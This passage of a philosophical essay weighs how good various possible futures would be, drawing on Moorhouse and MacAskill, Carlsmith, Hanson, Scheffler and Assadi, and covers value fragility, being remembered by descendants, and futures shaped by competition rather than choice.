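How bad a score of 0.08 is depends on what the score means. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and they define the scores in between by gambles. A future scores below 0.5 if a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

So any future with a positive score is better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many futures with low scores would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". One of them also warned, in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, that scoring futures this way can make those with tiny scores seem barren or hollow when they are not. In one of their illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 according to one moral theory and 0.0001 according to another. The people in it are equally happy either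 way, and the theories differ only over how much better things could have been.

We can also use the gambles to check a score. If the council's world is worth 0.08, then a gamble with an 8% chance of the best future and a 92% chance of extinction is exactly as good as that world. Most people would surely think the gamble was much worse. They might be failing to imagine how good the best future could be, or they might be right that multiplying gives the council's world too low a score. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They add that we could hope for such a gamble to happen and still think it wrong to choose it, because it would put other people at risk.

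How far a future falls short of the best one still matters when deciding what to work on. In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. Removing every risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Ensuring that the future is the best possible if we survive would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, 36 times as much. These figures are close to his own views, but he thinks improving the future is probably harder than ensuring that we survive.

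### Which moral views are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if many do. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy, for several different reasons.

On some views, value has no upper limit and twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. We could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even if we filled the other galaxies, we would have to find the best way of using matter and use it almost everywhere to achieve most of that value, because the best ways may be many times better than the ordinary ones.

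Other views put a limit on the value of the whole universe. In practice, these views still imply that more resources would produce roughly proportionately more value. The universe is so large, and probably contains so much other life, that everything humans do would change its total value only slightly, and even a curve that levels off is nearly straight over such a small range.

We could instead put a low limit on the value that humanity can add. Common-sense utopia might then come close to the limit, but we would have to decide how to count bad things. If we count goods and bads separately, each with its own limit, one bad star system among the 10²² we could reach might outweigh more than half of all the good we had done. If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, a near-best future becomes easy to reach, but the view has strange results. If a million galaxies of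 misery exactly cancelled out several million galaxies of happiness, adding a single happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best possible.

These arguments are ingenious, but most have little bearing on moral difference. The forgetful people agree with us on nearly everything, yet on the first kind of view they would score almost nothing if they stayed on one planet. A council that assigned spouses across a thousand galaxies would do far better, provided its people's lives were worth living. On this kind of view, a good future is a narrow target mainly because the universe is big. Only the view that counts bads separately gives much reason to object to the council in particular, since there would be shunned daughters on every world it settled. But few of us expect a society with our own values to be free of cruelty either.

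The argument also assumes that, for any two futures, one is better or they are equally good, which Moorhouse and MacAskill admit is a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks our way of life and the council's are too different to rank can't use their scale. Also, a narrow target doesn't mean that we will miss it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. MacAskill treats whether later people will aim at the good as a separate question.

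### Failing the same test

Carlsmith noticed that the argument for fragility isn't limited to alien minds. If slightly different values lead to a worthless universe when someone pursues them hard enough, then other people's values should worry us too.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a ruined future. Two utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, and each would fill the universe with a version that the other thought nearly worthless. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, so they disagree about the future even if they want the same kinds of things. Carlsmith extends the argument to changes within one person. Your values might shift slightly after you read a book, fall in love or get indigestion. If only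 exactly the right values will do, you can't trust anyone to decide the future except yourself as you are now.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. He argues that the usual reasons for fearing AI lead toward this conclusion unless something stops them. If those reasons proved that the council's people would make a worthless future, they would prove the same about the forgetful people and our grandchildren.

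A reader of Carlsmith's essay took this as a reason to doubt the argument. Every birth adds someone with different values and leaves the rest of us with a smaller share of power. If adding such people were bad for us, we should wish that the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of eight billion, and hardly anyone does. The comparison is imperfect, because no newborn will grow up to control the galaxy, but it suggests that different values are much less dangerous in people with limited power.

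One response is to deny that value is fragile. Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, points out that Yudkowsky's examples each leave out a value entirely, as if someone describing a face forgot to mention the nostrils. A computer that learns from many pictures of faces makes smaller mistakes and usually draws something we would accept as a face. A mind that had learned human values this way might create what we would recognise as "a wondrous utopia, just not the very best wondrous utopia" we could have imagined. Grace also thinks the result depends on whether people can correct mistakes faster than a flawed system gains power. The council does better on this second point, since its people can still reform their law. It does worse on the first, because they regard our freedom of choice as a kind of theft, which goes further than undervaluing it.

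Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) takes a middle position. He wrote it shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present methods will produce AIs with strange drives that end in catastrophe. Carlsmith grants that a slightly wrong long-term goal, pursued with extreme force, leads to a nearly worthless world. But he thinks rules of conduct tolerate more error. Suppose Bob and Sally both care about honesty but would disagree about some far-fetched cases. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, Bob's slightly different idea of honesty is no strong reason to expect him to lie there. An honest person rules out lying as she pursues her other goals, rather than trying to make the universe as honest as possible.

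This is somewhat reassuring about the people of another morality, whose code consists mostly of rules. Their idea of a promise might differ from ours in odd cases without making them any less reliable. But it doesn't reassure us about the marriages, where they disagree with us about an ordinary case that arises every time someone turns fifteen.

Someone might instead argue that our differences with the council are temporary by the reflective standard, because reflection would bring all humans to agree. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People share bodies, brains and ways of growing up, but he doubts that anyone has shown that this is enough. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay feared that even a future built on human morals might horrify him, and insisted that he would be horrified for as long as he pleased. Another predicted that his horror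 wouldn't last very long. We can't tell who was right without knowing what each of them would learn. Even if people never fully agreed, the remaining differences might make the future only slightly worse if value is not very fragile.

The last possibility is to accept the conclusion that almost anyone else's ideal future would be nearly worthless by our standards. This is a bleak view of one's friends, and it gives everybody a reason to seize control before somebody else does. But these problems arise mainly when we imagine one person remaking the universe. Carlsmith observes that human societies have never depended on everyone having the same values. Laws, elections and rival powers usually stop any one person from gaining unlimited power.

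He doesn't think dividing power is enough by itself. A universe shared between a maker of staples and a maker of drawing pins would have no dictator, but it would contain very little of value. Those who care about good things also need enough power to protect those things. In the council's society, someone would need enough standing to shelter a daughter who refuses.

### Descendants made of silicon

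Hanson thinks some very strange descendants of ours are already on the way. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 Quillette article, he argued that AIs are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our own behaviour and that of our descendants. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers want AIs to fit into our world, so they are giving them tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty. Those AIs will help build later ones and pass on the same tendencies.

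Hanson says that if AIs are our descendants, fighting them for being strange is an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection doesn't favour creatures that put their own generation ahead of later ones. He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anyone leaving Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed. He argues that taking sides may make sense once there are two rival groups, but until then the people in space are just some of our descendants, and we have no general reason to prefer those on Earth.

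In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies to Hanson's claims that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that our human descendants will be less like us than people expect. He thinks Hanson argues too little for the first. A mind can learn to fit into the human economy without sharing human values. Hanson expects the law to restrain AIs much as it restrains people, but it might not if AIs held most of the power. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds a point in Hanson's favour, that AIs learn from vast amounts of human writing and so probably acquire concepts such as honesty early on. He still thinks it quite likely that their motives will be strange.

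The second claim interests Carlsmith more. Hanson thinks reasoning played little part in past changes in values, and he expects competition, chance and new technology to keep changing them even without AI. Our human descendants might then have values that would horrify us even after we fully understood them. Hanson treats this possibility as a reason to worry less about AIs. Carlsmith answers that, if we care whether the future is good, it is a reason to worry more about humans.

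Hanson also uses the argument from ancestors, asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better question is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they left our values alone. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this doesn't help Hanson much, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change.

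Calling AIs our descendants also gives us no reason to approve of them, whatever they inherit. If they inherit friendship, curiosity and a love of liberty, we can approve of them for those qualities, whether or not we call them descendants. Natural selection doesn't give us a reason to approve either, since it also favoured the instincts that lead some animals to kill their rivals' young. A mother may love a son who has become a torturer, and keep visiting him in prison, without thinking he should have power over other people.

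Hanson is right, however, that strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject anyone. Carlsmith agrees, and says that Yudkowsky and those who share his fears don't object to a mind merely because it is made of silicon. Moorhouse and MacAskill list a society that owns conscious digital minds like any other software as a possible disaster, even if the minds enjoy their work. They also list the opposite danger, that digital minds with full voting rights would soon be able to outvote everyone else if they multiplied quickly. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might regard that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

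Carlsmith admits some discomfort with deciding what later minds will value, even where the alternative looks terrible. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that creates Bill, who cares about doing his duty. This doesn't brainwash Sally, since she never exists, but whoever moves the boulder has chosen, without asking anybody, which kind of person the world will contain. A council that redesigned people to accept their assigned marriages could describe its actions in the same way.

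## Whether it matters that we are remembered and continued

The descendants who have forgotten us agree with us on nearly every moral question, so worries about strange values don't apply to them. If their world lacks something, what's missing must have to do with their relation to us.

Descendants who have forgotten us have lost three things that are easy to confuse. They have no memory of individuals, so none of them has heard of Shakespeare. They know nothing of our culture, including our languages, songs and mistakes. And they have no sense of continuing what others began.

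Memory of individuals, knowledge of how they lived, and continuation of their work can each survive without the others. Few of us can name a great-great-grandmother, but we know roughly what people ate and believed in her day. An Egyptologist may know a great deal about a pharaoh and have no wish to continue his work. A baker may take pride in carrying on an old craft and know nothing about the people who started it.

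People can also carry on earlier work without realising it. The catastrophe that destroyed our records presumably left survivors, who taught their children to keep promises, and those children taught theirs. If so, the people who have forgotten us still owe their morality to us. If their founders instead worked it out independently, their agreement with us is a coincidence. Their daily life would look the same either way, but some arguments for wanting to be continued apply only if their values came from us.

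### The asteroid and the childless world

Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asked each member of his audience to suppose that they would live a normal life, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after they died. He used "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death, since he didn't believe that people live on after they die.

Scheffler thought that most people would be deeply dismayed to learn that humanity would end after their own deaths. Few would shrug because they would already be dead, or judge the news by weighing the love and joy that would end against the torture and misery that would also end. Most would lose interest in much of what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to continue, though she has always known that a cure might not come in her lifetime and this has never put her off. So in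 one respect, Scheffler argued, her own death matters less to her than having nobody come after her.

Some of the dismay is for friends and family, who would die early. To set this aside, Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still expect a full life, yet apathy spreads, and the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler couldn't prove that people would react like this, so he asked his audience to accept as a working assumption that they would lose confidence in the value of many activities, though relief from pain would still matter to them and friendship probably would too.

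He explained the reaction partly by what valuing something involves. People who value something normally want it to last and see reasons to help it last. Death ends their ability to help, although a will can extend their influence a little. People also join traditions, which he described as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond any one life or generation. A cellist who teaches, for example, can see herself as looking after something that will one day belong to others.

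The rest of Scheffler's explanation concerns how we feel about the time after our deaths. If people who care about us will outlive us, we can imagine the future as a place where we belong, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Many people feel that to be gone is to be forgotten. Scheffler admits that this may look irrational, since a woman is no less dead because her friends remember her, and they will die soon enough too. But he finds it hard to say what is wrong with the wish to be remembered, because it involves no false belief or error of reasoning. Belonging to a nation or a religion can serve the same purpose, because someone who belongs can think that she would feel at home among its later members even if they have never heard of her.

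By this account, the forgetful people's future is better for us than it sounds. Our cancer researcher would be sorry to learn that her results burned with everything else and that somebody had to find the cure again. Most of our traditions have ended or lost their history, but our most important values have lasted, and a visitor from our time would soon feel at home. The people of another morality remember us but don't share our values. They have studied us closely and would recognise the visitor at once, but they would think her greedy for wanting to choose her own husband, so it isn't obvious in which future she would be lonelier.

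Scheffler thinks most of us hope that later people will share our most important values. But he thinks human survival matters to us beyond this, even though we know that values will change and that we would not welcome some of the changes. If humans died out, a new species of nonhuman persons might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours. In a later reply to critics, he admitted that matters might be different if we expected our human successors to be thoroughly and irredeemably depraved. This is a large concession, because it means that the mere existence of later people isn't enough to sustain our confidence in what we do. But it doesn't apply to the council's people or the contented people, since neither group is depraved.

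Distance in time may also matter. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler isn't sure why this is funny when the asteroid is not. He suggests that we need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, and that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. If so, we may mind being forgotten in ten thousand years much less than being forgotten by our grandchildren in fifty.

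Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that the comparison between our own deaths and the end of humanity is fallacious. In James's novel, everyone alive will die, as we all will, and nobody will replace them. People find the combination catastrophic, but that doesn't show which part is worse. Hiller imagines a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she loses the apples, she can manage on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges too, she dies. This doesn't mean that oranges matter more than apples, because she could have lost them in the other order. Hiller recommends asking social scientists how much people value future generations. His objection is sound, but it affects only the claim that later people matter *more* to us than we do, and they could still matter a great deal.

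Another difficulty is that all of Scheffler's examples involve later people who are continuous with us. Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, thinks that if our culture died out and another replaced it, we would see this as very much like doomsday. Someone worried about nuclear war would not be much comforted to hear that foreigners would eventually resettle the country. But Altshuler doesn't think this supports nationalists who fear that immigrants will swamp them, because cultures usually merge gradually, and newcomers can use and build on what we make. On this view, whether anything survived the forgetful people's catastrophe matters more than what it destroyed.

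### Hope without the wish to be continued

Seana Shiffrin, who commented on the lectures, agreed that the end of humanity would dismay us but explained the dismay differently. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thought we would chiefly mourn the practice of valuing things and acting for reasons. Some valuable things ought to end, and seeing an old value give way to a new one can be hard without being dispiriting. Doomsday dispirits us because valuable things would end for no reason or for bad reasons. If another rational species followed us and appreciated what we had valued and why, she would find human extinction less troubling.

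This explains more exactly what went wrong for the forgetful people. If they had read our poems and come to prefer their own, our poetry would have ended for a reason, but instead it ended when the poems burned. The people of another morality gave up our freedom of choice after arguing about it, and they know what we valued. But they don't appreciate it, so they would give us only half the comfort that Shiffrin had in mind.

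She also imagined us discovering that aliens had created us recently and planted false evidence of a long human past. She thought this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that we had no future. If she is right, the forgetful people are missing their past, which matters less than having a future. They would probably be shaken to learn how much came before their city, but then continue their work.

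Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, agrees that we have reason to hope for a human future but denies that the hope depends on a wish to be continued. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can be distressed for the last generation, who will watch their projects fail and their loved ones die. Someone who judges by outcomes can want more good lives, and will keep a choir going because singing is good, however old the choir is. Cholbi also questions the link between valuing something and wanting to preserve it, since childhood is valuable but it would be misguided to want to remain a child.

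Cholbi suspects that people who wish to be continued see their lives as stories. The philosopher Galen Strawson contrasts such people with those he calls Episodics, who have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. An Episodic has no story for later people to finish, but she can still hope that humanity survives, because the world would be better for it. Cholbi considers her hope at least as virtuous as the storyteller's, which he calls "strangely egoistic".

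The charge of egoism is fair to only some of these wishes. Suppose a composer hopes that people will sing her mass in three hundred years. If she would be just as glad for them to sing it under somebody else's name, she cares about the music, which isn't egoistic. If that would make her no happier than if the score had been lost, she mainly wants to be famous. Most composers probably fall somewhere in between.

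The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a different objection in her review of Scheffler's 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*. The book gives four kinds of reason to worry about them: our activities are worth more if humanity survives, we love humanity, we value things such as singing and jokes that would disappear with it, and we and later people depend on each other. Greaves replies that much of this describes what we already care about without showing that we are right to care. Someone who asks why she should worry about future generations will also ask why she should love humanity.

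Greaves finds the first kind of reason especially awkward. If it appeals to self-interest, she thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to whether we feel better about our everyday lives when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. The book rejects this reading and says that future people don't matter to us *solely* because we have an interest in their survival. But then, she argues, the reasons reduce to ones that utilitarians already accept, namely that future people matter and that we are decent enough to recognize this.

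However, the fixed standard requires only a description of what we care about. If people now living want to be continued, a future that breaks with us completely is somewhat worse by that standard, whether or not the wish has any deeper justification. Greaves's objection matters more for the reflective standard, because we might stop wanting to be continued after thinking about it for longer. She observes that wanting to be needed is common but not obviously healthy, and that we could instead learn to appreciate what is good here and now.

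### Can later people harm us?

In the eighteenth century, Joseph Addison described an old college fellow whose colleagues pressed him to do something for their successors. He grew peevish and said, "I would fain see Posterity do something for us." Philosophers have often assumed that posterity can't. Golding, for example, argued that people centuries from now could not return our favours.

The philosopher John O'Neill argued in 1993 that later people can benefit or harm us, even though we will never meet them. His reason was that how well our lives go depends partly on whether our projects succeed, and many of our projects are unfinished when we die. Later people can complete, ruin or abandon them.

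Suppose a woman spends forty years restoring a marsh. Her successors might ruin her work by draining the marsh for a car park, or abandon it by letting the sluices fail and the marsh silt up. They might also look after the marsh perfectly without knowing that she existed. The forgetful people are like these last successors, at least where slavery is concerned.

Epicurus raised the oldest doubt about harming the dead. He taught that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as our own deaths. Many philosophers answer with what Cholbi calls the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would have been had she lived longer. This answer doesn't help O'Neill, because draining the marsh a century after the woman's death doesn't deprive her of any time or experience. He needs a theory on which success itself contributes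 to well-being, such as the desire theory in Parfit's example of the failed parent.

Even with such a theory, it is hard to say when the harm occurs. After the woman's death there is nobody to harm, and while she was alive the marsh was thriving. George Pitcher proposed in the 1980s that the victim is the living woman. The whole time she was working, it was true that her work would come to nothing, although nobody knew it. This doesn't require later events to change earlier ones. The outbreak of war in 1939 made it true that the war of 1914 was the first of two world wars, without changing anything that happened in the earlier war.

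Pitcher's answer explains how later events can change what is true of a life, but not all such truths affect how well the life went. No soldier was worse off because his war turned out to be the first of two. Whether the woman was worse off depends on whether success is part of a good life or only something she hoped for, and an argument about timing won't settle that.

Even if later people can harm us, they don't necessarily wrong us by doing so. Those who abolished slavery ruined the plans of planters who had built up estates for their grandsons, and it would be absurd to hold this against them. Simone de Beauvoir's account of projects, which Altshuler sets beside Scheffler's, allows for this. Beauvoir thought that everything we achieve is only a "point of departure" for others. When we take up a project, we hope that free people will carry it further, but they may refuse, or use it in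 ways we would have hated. The woman with the marsh can fairly hope that her successors won't drain it out of carelessness, but she can't fairly demand that they keep it if they need the land to feed themselves.

### Keeping particular things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to want particular valuable things to survive, and that we should regret their destruction even when something better replaces them. Suppose we could either add a new thing worth 5 units of value to what we have, or destroy an existing thing worth 5 and replace it with one worth 10. The total rises by 5 either way, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but Cohen would prefer the first option because it keeps the existing thing. He called this attitude small-c conservatism and thought that everyone sane has it to some degree.

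One of the forgetful people may have written an epic slightly better than the *Iliad*. The world would then contain as much good poetry as before, but Cohen would still regret the loss of the *Iliad*. We also regret the loss of most of Sophocles' plays, though nobody alive has read them. He wrote more than a hundred, and only seven survive. This regret counts against a utilitarian who might say that we mind losing the *Iliad* only because we are attached to it. Perhaps we just want more Sophocles, but few classicists would trade the seven surviving plays for seven better ones by someone else.

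Masny's *The Shape of History* uses a similar conservatism to ask whether an improving history is better than a declining one with the same total good. Masny borrows an example from Johann Frick, in which people live like mayflies, with each generation laying its eggs and vanishing without trace before the next hatches. Later generations live better if storms become rarer and worse if storms become more frequent. Masny thinks neither history is better, because no generation can hand anything on to the next.

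He compares this with a society that starts out equal and lets itself become unequal, and another that starts out unequal and becomes equal when it discovers resources that happen to help the poor. Even if both are equal for the same length of time, the first history seems worse, because its people neglected something valuable they already had. On this account, failing to preserve such things is bad in itself, but preserving them is not good in itself. If it were, we would have a reason to create things just to preserve them.

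Masny adds that the loss must be connected with somebody's actions or attitudes, so it matters how the forgetful people came to forget us. The loss counts against their history in this way if an earlier generation let the last archive rot because a new roof was too expensive, but not if a volcano buried it. On Cohen's view, we can regret a loss even if nobody is to blame for it. This seems closer to how people feel, since those who mourn the library of Alexandria would feel little better if they learned that lightning had destroyed it.

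Neither view gives much support to the hope of being remembered personally. Some things, such as firework displays, should not last. Even when something should last, its maker's name may not need to. We have kept the *Iliad* for well over two thousand years while knowing almost nothing about Homer.

### If nearly everyone is forgotten anyway

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues that the desire for fame isn't merely vain. In his view, it can be good for a person to be important if she makes a real difference for the better through her own agency. Important achievements also deserve wide recognition, so it can make sense to want fame even after death. If he is right, descendants who have forgotten us fail to give some of us the recognition we deserve. They may live free of smallpox without having heard of the disease or the people who eradicated it. But being forgotten would not make those people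 or their achievement any less important.

For most people, the recognition would not have lasted long anyway. In a 2019 study described in Nautilus, Cristian Candia and colleagues measured how attention to cultural products fades with age. They counted citations of physics papers and American patents, plays of songs that had made the Billboard chart, YouTube views of film trailers, and visits to the Wikipedia pages of successful athletes. They compared items that had been about equally successful, because fame itself attracts attention.

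Their model combines two kinds of collective memory. As *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) explains the distinction, people sustain communicative memory through everyday conversation, while cultural memory passes to later generations by other means. In Candia's model those means are physical records. Attention from conversation dies away at a rate *p* and passes into records at a rate *r*. Attention from records fades at a slower rate *q*. If the total starts at *N*, then after *t* years it is

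S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

The first exponential falls quickly and the second slowly. With invented rates of *p* = 0.20, *r* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.02 a year, and a starting level of 100, attention would fade like this:

| Years | From conversation | From records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 29 | 13 | 42 |
| 20 | under 1 | 14 | 15 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 8 | 8 |
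| 100 | almost 0 | 3 | 3 |

This two-rate curve fitted the data better than the simpler curves earlier researchers had used. The conversational phase was shortest for music, at about 5.6 years, and longest for the athletes' biographies, at 20 to 30 years. Clicks and citations are only indirect signs of memory, and an item's share of attention can shrink just because new items keep arriving. The curve describes change from year to year, and the fall can be much steeper over days. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) follows mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. The burst of talk fell below a steady background level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. The study treated that background, which the figures had apparently built up during their lifetimes, as constant over the 400 days it covered.

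All these people were well known. Hardly anyone will mention the rest of us once those who knew us have died, whatever our descendants are like. So if a future were bad because its people didn't remember us individually, every human future would be bad, and so would the present, since we have forgotten almost everyone who ever lived, including whoever first baked bread or sewed a coat. We may feel a little sorry about that, but we don't think it ruins our world.

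Being forgotten may still be bad for us, just as death may be bad for each of us even though everyone dies. But a loss that nearly everybody suffers in every possible future gives us little reason to prefer one future to another. Descendants who forgot us would do worse than other descendants mainly by losing the few names that would otherwise have lasted, along with the culture that the rest of us helped to make.

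Some writers find consolation in what outlasts us. Hans Morgenthau, writing about nuclear war in 1961, thought that everyone from the peasant to the founder of a church tries to outlive death through what he leaves behind. Ideally people remember him for it, but he lives on in it even if they don't. Altshuler starts from Parfit's idea that what matters in survival is continuity between mental states. He concludes that a person literally continues to exist, in a reduced form, if later people care about some of the things she cared about, even if they don't remember her.

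It is hard to accept that we survive in later people just because they share our values. Two strangers who both love chess don't live on in each other. There must at least be a connection between the earlier person's love of the game and the later person's. So it matters whether the people who have forgotten us got their values from us. If their founders learned them from survivors who had learned them from our grandchildren, our values have shaped theirs, even though none of them knows it. If the founders began from nothing, we are no more present in their world than in a world of kindly aliens. Even in the first case, "influence" seems a better word than "survival".

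### A record of mistakes

The forgetful people's ignorance matters more when we consider what they might do next. They are right to reject slavery, but they have never heard the case for it, so they don't know how convincing it once sounded to intelligent people. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and later slave owners quoted scripture in slavery's defense. Suppose somebody in the oldest city proposes that, for their own good, debtors should belong to their creditors until they have paid. The citizens would have to answer this as if it were a new idea. John Stuart Mill feared that people who never hear a true opinion challenged will hold it as a dead dogma, and may give it up when they hear even a weak argument against it.

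Knowledge of the past also gives people a reason to doubt themselves. We know that kind and thoughtful people kept slaves, so we can't assume that we would notice if we were doing something equally terrible. The forgetful people have nine hundred years of history, which may include some bad mistakes of their own. But if none was as bad as slavery, they could easily conclude that decent people don't do such terrible things.

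This use of memory doesn't make up for what happened. The philosopher David Velleman suggests that when someone learns from her own misfortune, the lesson can cancel the harm it did to her life. Masny doubts that this works across generations. We have learned a lot from centuries of discrimination by race and sex, but it is implausible that these lessons cancel what the victims suffered. The lessons benefit people who can still avoid repeating the mistake, and the forgetful people, through no fault of their own, have failed to protect them.

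Keeping records doesn't guarantee that our descendants will learn the right lesson either. The people of another morality and the contented people both know our history, and neither group has learned what we would have hoped from it. Real communities have kept feuds going for generations by remembering old injuries. A record of past errors helps only people who can recognise errors and are willing to look for their own.

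The forgetful people have the conscience for this and lack only a record of the past. They wouldn't need many names, but they would need to know that people once owned one another, how the owners defended it, who objected, and what changed people's minds. Finding one book that explained this would do them more good than finding portraits of us.

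## How competition and drift could produce values nobody chose

Hardly anyone today would choose a future in which people had no conscience or had forgotten us, but it could arrive without anyone choosing it. A future is unsteered if its values result from competition, chance and many separate choices rather than anyone's plan. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

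Assadi calls a future evolutionary if the world ends up persistently and significantly different from what its most powerful actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose. Such a future needn't be bad, because the definition concerns only how it came about. If those actors would have settled on a compromise that left all of them a little dissatisfied, he counts the result as chosen. Markets and elections don't make a future evolutionary if somebody set them up for a purpose.

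The council that assigns everyone a spouse at fifteen could have arisen by choice or through competition. Its founders might have debated the law and voted for it. Or villages that married off their children early might have had more grandchildren than their neighbours, spread onto the neighbours' land, and come to regard the custom as sacred. We would object to the marriages in both cases, but in the second, nobody could ever have prevented the law by arguing against it.

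### How farming replaced foraging

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could get more food from a given area of land than foragers, so they had larger populations. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers could move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band that preferred foraging could continue only as long as its neighbours left it alone.

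Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, adds that nobody chose what came with farming either, including powerful states, widespread slavery and stricter divisions between men and women. He thinks the same is true of the modern world. He argues that while competition is strong or values drift substantially, no generation really gets to choose the future, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

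People who fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future are therefore worried about losing something humanity has never had. Garfinkel separates whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome from whether the outcome will be worse. Foragers had no say over farming, and we may have as little say over what AI brings, but the result could be much worse by our values than farming was by theirs.

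He suggests three more precise worries. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives, they might be unusually dissatisfied with the world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control. Any of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Dissatisfaction is a poor test by itself, since the contented people have none. Missing the chance to take control is a loss only if the generation that took it would have chosen something better than what happens otherwise.

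One reader replied that humanity could lose the potential to control its future without ever having controlled it. This seems right, since a man born in prison has never been free but still loses something if his release becomes impossible.

### Three things that could prevent it

Societies today seem able to keep costly practices despite competition. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and relaxing the rules would probably help their economies. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, if people can extract only so much wealth from fixed resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth may then bring everyone back to the edge of survival, where costly practices are hard to keep. Second, technology now changes too quickly for the institutions that suit one period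 to spread everywhere before the next begins, but they would have time to spread if it slowed down.

He considers three conditions that might still let people choose. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but have effects nobody wants. Such a government might grow out of today's international bodies, or one country might conquer the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar burst of growth could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years before breaking up would have governed for only a tiny part of the time left for life on Earth. A world government might also be a tyranny, and its subjects would have no outside world to compare it with.

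Strong coordination could have the same effect without a government above the parties. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, and the group enforced the rules itself.

Rivals who distrust one another find this harder. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they consider splitting the disputed land 60–40 instead of fighting. The weaker country has reason to refuse, because holding 60% of the land would make its rival stronger, and the rival might then demand the rest.

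New technology might help rivals make and enforce agreements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI delegates could negotiate using secret information, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. Assadi mentions that rivals might jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, but he also describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear weapons inspection software that looked trustworthy and was secretly rigged to give false results. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

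A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because people could ignore their competitors without losing their land. Foragers on the Andaman Islands were safe from farmers until ships could reach them. The contented people would probably need similar protection. They are slow to anger and give their food away, so without it more ambitious neighbours could have driven them off their land long ago.

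### A lower bound

If none of the three conditions holds, Assadi finds it difficult to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future. This lets him put a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

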